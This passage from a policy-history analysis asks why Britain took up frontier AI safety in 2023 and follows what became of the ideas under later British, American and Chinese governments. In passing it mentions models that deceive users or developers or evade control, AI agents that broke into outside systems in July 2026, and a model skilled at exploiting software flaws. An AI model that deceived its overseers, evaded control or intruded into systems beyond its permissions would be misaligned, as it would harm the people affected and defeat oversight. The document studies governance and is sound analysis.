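The dates give the hook explanation some support. The £100 million and the taskforce, modelled on the one that had bought Covid vaccines, both existed before safety became their main purpose. The government's wish to lead also predated its focus on safety. Safety was a convenient subject because nobody had yet taken the lead on it. Clifford told MPs that AI was already on the agendas of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, but that nobody had held an international meeting about AI safety.

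On the other hand, if safety had been only a hook, the underlying plan should have stayed the same, and it changed. In April the government wanted to develop British capability and help businesses adopt AI. By October its taskforce was recruiting people to find out whether models could help with biological attacks or deceive their users. Officials who wanted only a better label could have renamed the original work. A government seeking prestige would also have had no obvious use for model weights. The hook explanation accounts well for why Sunak wanted a summit, but much less well for how the taskforce spent its money.

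Inviting China fits either account. Hawks in Sunak's party objected, but his team went ahead because they thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Someone who believed the danger was global would act this way, but a Chinese signature also made the summit look more impressive.

### ChatGPT as a shared shock

ChatGPT had been public for about four months when ministers published the white paper. They discussed large language models in it and still thought action would be premature, so the release of ChatGPT cannot fully explain the change of policy. The government may have reacted to the release late, because white papers take a long time to write and this one followed an approach the government had set out in July 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, too late to have much effect on the text.

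The main new development between March and June was a series of warnings, which began with the open letter about a pause, followed by the resignation from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the field, and then the statement of 30 May. These warnings were partly reactions to the new models and partly attempts to change policy, so they belong to both the shock and the advocacy.

Two academic studies cover this period. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) examined British policy using methods of policy analysis that emphasise the role of ideas. Cheung found that Britain changed its approach in response to a *perceived* crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity, and that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology was becoming a distinct form of power. This is probably the published account closest to what the dates suggest, since it explains the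 change by both an event and an interpretation of it. But it doesn't separate belief from pressure or hook, because the framing could have influenced Sunak in any of these ways. An analyst who sets out to study ideas is also likely to find that they mattered.

Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix*, compared the British summit with two other early responses to generative AI, the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the OECD. Using research on policy frames, Ulnicane found that all of them framed generative AI mostly as a matter of managing risks. They paid little attention to what the technology was for, gave the public a limited role, and left a few rich countries in charge. Ulnicane calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix".

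Ulnicane's comparison was not a test of causes, but it is useful here. If several bodies with different advisers all began to talk about managing risk after ChatGPT's release, the release probably explains much of that talk. It explains less about which risks Britain chose to focus on, since using ChatGPT would not have led ministers to test for risks from biological weapons or loss of control.

### A verdict on each explanation

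| Explanation | Verdict | Main reason | Missing record that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Supported | Officials reasoned with the idea, asked for costly access and changed the taskforce's work | Sunak's briefing for 24 May and a note of what he said |
| Pressure from advocates | Undecided for the turn in June; supported for the voluntary terms that followed | Companies had access and later resisted successfully, but nobody has shown that they or the researchers threatened or offered anything in May | Letters, messages and meeting notes between Downing Street, the companies and the researchers from April to June |
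| Hook | Weakened as a full explanation | The work changed as well as the label, though the wish to lead came first | Papers comparing possible subjects for a summit |
| Shared shock | Weakened as a full explanation | Ministers knew about ChatGPT when they called action premature, and it did not reveal the dangers they chose to test for | Internal assessments of GPT-4 and other new models from March to June |

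The explanations are largely compatible. Sunak may have wanted Britain to lead on something, become worried about frontier AI after ChatGPT and the warnings that followed, and accepted terms the companies would agree to. The idea had been in a government strategy since 2021 without much effect, so it probably took the shock of ChatGPT, the campaign or both to change policy. The company heads could also have spent the whole May meeting on economic growth, which would have given the taskforce little reason to change direction.

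The government will not normally release its papers from that spring until 2043. The most useful would be the briefing that officials gave Sunak before he met the company heads. If it proposed a safety summit and made the case for worrying about extinction, its author and sources would show how the idea reached him. If it covered only investment and public services, he had either come to the idea himself or heard it from someone outside official channels, and Clifford's messages would be the next place to look.

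## What happened to the ideas when governments changed

Sunak's government lost office in July 2024 and Biden left the White House six months later, so their successors could drop anything they didn't find useful. One would expect work that rested on officials' beliefs to survive the change, but not a label adopted for convenience.

### Britain

During the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, which Sunak had not done. Peter Kyle, who had mocked Sunak for refusing to rush to regulate, became technology secretary.

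In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* reports that the institute also rewrote its public materials, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removing references to "unequal outcomes", "harming individual welfare" and "public accountability". The technology secretary at the time questioned whether the institute's staff should be studying bias, discrimination or freedom of expression at all.

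Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, concludes that Britain and the United States are erasing the vocabulary and expertise of AI safety. That is true of the vocabulary, but the deleted phrases describe the everyday harms that critics thought the Bletchley summit had neglected, and have little to do with the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. The change of name therefore harmed the critics' agenda more than the frontier researchers'.

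The international network of AI safety institutes continued its joint testing. Rachovitsa notes that Britain co-led the last two rounds, while the United States took part in neither. Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the network, but the other members refused.

This is some evidence against the hook explanation. A government that saw safety only as a way to raise Britain's standing would have had good reason to stop the tests once the US government lost interest. Labour dropped the safety label but kept the tests. But the tests could also have continued through inertia, because the institute already had staff, a budget and working relationships with the companies. Security officials would also have wanted tests for weapons and cyberattacks whatever they thought of AI safety research.

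Loss of control is a better test because security officials were less likely to raise it. Kyle called that risk "catastrophic" in 2025, which suggests that the idea had outlasted the ministers who brought it in. But the government's statements about AI were mostly about growth and public services. Campaigners were still asking ministers that year to keep the promise about the institute's legal status.

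### The United States in 2025

After Trump revoked Biden's order, companies no longer had to report on their most capable models, and the term "dual-use foundation model" lost its main official use. In June 2025 his administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rachovitsa reports that the institute's parent agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them.

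CAISI still has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the tests focus on national security, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. So the American institute changed in much the same way as the British one.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has sections on evaluating frontier models for national security risks and on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. It also tells officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guidance on AI risk. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), which Trump signed the same day and George Mason University has reproduced, says the country must lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities", treating the frontier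 as something to reach before China does.

Biden's order defined the models it covered without calling them "frontier" models. The word became more prominent in presidential orders under Trump, who had cancelled the main federal rule on such models. Counting uses of "frontier" would suggest that the researchers' influence grew in 2025, just as companies' duties disappeared.

### The review of frontier models in 2026

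In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May the White House had drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release. Trump withdrew it hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #170* that the investor David Sacks and others had intervened to stop the order, and thought most of it was probably gone for good.

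Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Just Security points out that both versions were voluntary. The revision cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30 and added a clause ruling out any mandatory licence. The clause was a smaller concession than it seems because, as Just Security argued in another article, the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute. The shorter review was a real concession to opponents, whose pressure weakened the plan but did not stop it.

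According to the text published by the White House, the order uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, not training compute, to determine which models are "covered". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, rejects the view that Trump was quietly borrowing from Biden and calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation than Biden's order had. The benchmark is closer to the original idea of a dangerous capability because it measures the ability itself, but it measures only cyber capabilities, and outsiders can't inspect it.

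The government soon went beyond the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad release in July. The think tank, a critic of the administration, calls this de facto licensing and considers Biden's requirements small in comparison.

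The export controls and the request to OpenAI more likely came from some officials' worry about what the new models could do than from retaliation, even though the president had campaigned against rules of this kind. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Defense Department, so the export controls could have been retaliation. But that doesn't explain the request to OpenAI, which was not in that dispute.

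Officials finished the review framework in early August but didn't publish it. It would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework doesn't restrict open models after release. Officials concerned only with dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to exempt a model for being cheap. The exemption makes more sense as a way to protect small developers, or American open models that compete with Chinese ones.

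The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things nobody outside could establish. This secrecy makes it easy to go wrong when tracing the framework's wording. The Center for American Progress says covered models are "best described as" general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which repeats the British summit's 2023 definition word for word. Because this description is the think tank's own, it shows that the British wording had reached Washington, but not that the White House had adopted it.

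### What the new governments dropped and kept

| Word, concept or rule | What happened | Details |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Safety Institute", Britain | Renamed | AI Security Institute, February 2025 |
| "AI Safety Institute", United States | Renamed | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Bias, inequality and other social harms | Mostly dropped in both countries | Removed from the British institute's materials and from American guidance |
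| Tests for weapons and cyber risks | Kept in both countries | Still voluntary, at least formally |
| "Dual-use foundation model" | Dropped | "Covered frontier model" fills a similar role from June 2026 |
| Companies' duty to report to the federal government | Dropped | A bill in Congress would create new duties |
| Compute threshold of 10^26 | Dropped by the president, kept by the states | The same bill would restore it at federal level |
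| Loss of control, Britain | Kept, with less prominence | Kyle still called it "catastrophic" |
| Loss of control, United States | Absent from the June 2026 order | Named in the bill |

That bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows California's SB 53 so closely that the drafters must have worked from it or from another bill based on it. It has the same figures of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, and the same clause on a model that evades control.

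The few differences are more informative. The House bill adds "cyber" to the weapons a model must not help develop, which restores much of what California's legislators had cut on cyberattacks. By then lawmakers had seen from Mythos what such help might look like.

The bill also brings back mandatory outside checks, which California and New York had both cut. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need an assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization". Illinois had already added a third-party audit to its version of the law, as thezvi noted in May. Two legislatures had dropped the idea, and it reappeared in others within about a year, as we would expect whether its supporters believed in it or its advocates simply kept pressing.

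One clause would work against the bill's own purpose. It requires a Commerce Department official to set the compute threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, accounting for better algorithms, but it lets the official only raise the threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 3 × 10^25 in two years and fall outside the law, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold that falls. Whoever wrote this clause was more worried about covering too many models than too few, though the bill's stated aim gives equal weight to both errors.

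The sponsors describe the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill shows that the ideas had survived a change of party in Congress as well as in the White House, in the sense that Republicans were now willing to put their names to them. The copied definitions don't show what those Republicans believe about loss of control. They may have wanted one national rule and used what the states had already written.

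### China

Western AI companies and safety campaigners have much less access to Chinese officials than to British or American ones. If the same ideas appear in Chinese texts, pressure from Western advocates is unlikely to be why. Chinese officials could still have borrowed the ideas from abroad or reached them by watching the same technology.

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a China-based body, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The report defines frontier AI as models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents and robots built on them. It sets no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute, on the grounds that the frontier moves.

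The missing threshold shows only that the drafters did not copy American law. It is not evidence of independent thinking, because the British definition of 2023 had no threshold either, and the summit it served also covered some specialised systems. The rest of the report strongly suggests borrowing. It recommends "dangerous capability evaluations" before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance, and it cites the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

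The report's two leaders are Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and a Beijing AI safety institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who challenged Jack Stilgoe in 2023 over who coined "frontier AI". The contributors include staff of SaferAI, a European safety organisation, and people from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Because some Western advocates helped to write the report, it is a poor test of what Chinese experts would write without them. The World Internet Conference also says that the report represents no country's position.

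Government documents are better evidence, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) collects several. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards added "prevent loss of control" to its principles for governing AI.

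Zhang and colleagues write that other countries are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's, but their own evidence is more mixed. The emergency framework does look home-grown, because officials fitted AI into the single system China has used to respond to disasters since the early 2000s, which has four phases running from prevention to recovery.

In September 2024, several prominent Chinese scientists signed a statement with foreign experts that called for AI "emergency preparedness", three months before the standards committee released its first draft guide on the subject. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The framework is a Chinese version of a scaling policy. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and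 it measures biological risk with existing international benchmarks. The researchers who wrote the study also want China to require such policies, so they have a reason to present them as something every government is arriving at anyway.

The most likely explanation is that Chinese officials already wanted AI to be controllable, as they want most technologies to be, and borrowed the more specific ideas of capability thresholds and tests. Europe did something similar when it put safety researchers' list of dangers into its own legal category of systemic risk. The borrowed ideas have so far had less legal force in China. Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing measures mainly deal with content and ordinary security, and that the standards committee's document on loss of control is guidance.

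Shared words are weaker evidence of influence when one text is translated than when both are in English. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the distinction Britain drew by renaming its institute would be hard to make in Chinese. The same problem affects the year's most striking Chinese text. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

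The British mathematician I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" in 1965 to describe machines designing ever better machines, and AI safety researchers have used the term ever since. In English, the phrase alone would be good evidence of borrowing. But jacquesthibs says that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The combination of the term, misaligned goals and a threat to survival is less likely to be a coincidence. Whoever wrote the essay had probably met the argument before, directly or through other Chinese writers.

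It is much less clear whether the Party believes it. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Three days after it appeared, Xi met Trump, who said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The essay could have helped prepare for an agreement that Xi wanted for diplomatic reasons. American companies had no obvious way to press *Qiushi* to publish it, so it does at least show that the idea spread beyond the reach of their lobbying.

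### Briefings in Westminster

In Britain the record of advocacy is unusually open because campaigners have described their meetings with MPs and peers. They asked for an independent regulator and a licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They also wanted cloud companies to track hardware and identify customers above 10^17 operations per second. The regulator would have the power to ban superintelligent systems and AI that improves itself.

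The campaigners had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that they mostly did not. A politician's background, such as technical training or past work on regulation, mattered more than party. Politicians often assumed that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. Loss of control became easier for them to understand when campaigners explained that developers train these systems and don't write their behaviour line by line.

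That sounds like persuasion, since the campaigners had little to offer these politicians and even less to threaten them with. But the account comes from people with a reason to think their meetings went well, and an MP who agrees during a briefing may forget it by the next day. The campaigners also got much less than they asked for. While the briefings went on, ministers took "safety" out of the institute's name and talked about growth. Campaigners can evidently win sympathy in parliament without changing what the government does, because few of the people they persuade have authority over its decisions.

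The requests could still help a later investigator. The campaigners' figure for computing clusters, 10^17, is a thousandth of the one in Biden's order. If that figure ever appears in a British bill, the campaigners will be the obvious place to look for its source.

### "Superintelligence" as a warning and as a brand

Safety researchers call AI far more capable than people "superintelligence", and they have mostly used the word to warn about losing control of it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used it the same way in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The magazine *Reason* reported that their bill would outlaw such systems and AI with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law.

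In the same month Trump took up the word for the opposite purpose. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, he told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and vowed to encourage the technology. A week later he signed an order to replace the older term, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October he was calling people who said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, although, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, the order binds only federal agencies.

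The order adopts only the word. It applies the term to all AI, including systems that nobody considers superintelligent, and drops the warning. A search of federal documents from 2027 may find "super intelligence" thousands of times, but almost none of those uses will be evidence that safety researchers influenced anybody.

The term "recursive self-improvement", for AI that builds better AI, has kept its meaning better. In November Casar called a ban on it a priority for the next Congress. Staff of the major Western laboratories had also asked the US government, in a statement Clark reproduces, to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

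A ban goes much further than tools for setting the pace. If Casar pursues one, pressure from those signatories can't be the whole explanation, because they did not request one. He could have taken the companies' description of the danger and drawn his own conclusion, or listened to campaigners who wanted a ban from the start. His early drafts and the groups he consulted would help tell these explanations apart.

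### Did new capabilities revive the ideas without any advocate?

A simpler explanation for much of what happened in 2026 is that the technology became frightening. Advocates had been active throughout 2025, but the federal government had moved away from them. Then Mythos appeared, and within two months a president who had cancelled Biden's rules signed his own order on frontier models. The law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) calls the new models the catalyst for the change. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited a "massive wake-up call" from the vulnerabilities AI had found. His account deserves some weight because, as an advocate, he had reason to credit his own side instead.

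The content of the June order also supports the view that officials were responding to an event. The order covers cyber capabilities, which Mythos had just made visible, but omits biological weapons and loss of control, where Mythos had revealed nothing comparable.

Trump's own statements also shift with events. In mid-September he was playing down the need for new guardrails, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). Two weeks later he announced an accord with company leaders that includes internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". It is hard to find a settled belief about the danger in these statements, yet the reviews of new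 models continued.

The explanation works less well for the FRONTIER Act. Its clauses on loss of control, and on models that deceive their developers, use nearly the same words as a law California enacted ten months before the incidents of July 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems. The incidents therefore can't be the source of the bill's definitions, though they may have helped it find sponsors.

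When Washington responded to Mythos, it already had a testing centre with agreements for early access to models, and a name for the class of models it was worried about. Both came out of the policies of 2023 and 2024. Without them, officials might have taken longer to act or relied on export controls alone, a much cruder tool. Officials also learned about Mythos from Anthropic, which had been asking for regulation for years and chose to publicise what its model could do, where a company with different views might have said less.

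Safety advocates had foreseen this sequence. At the Paris summit of early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Afterward, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, a co-author of the 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities, advised colleagues to have blueprints for regulation ready for when interest returned. Whittlestone suggested that a "stunning new capability" or a high-profile failure might bring it back, and so accepted that advocates could not create the moment themselves. But the revival of 2026 was not free of advocacy, because advocates had spent the quiet period preparing for it.

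The shock therefore explains better than belief or advocacy why the American reversal came when it did and why the June order was so narrow. Earlier ideas explain the form of the response and most of the House bill's text. A White House draft of the review plan from before April 2026 would change that judgement, because it would show that some officials wanted to examine frontier models before Mythos gave them a reason the president would accept.
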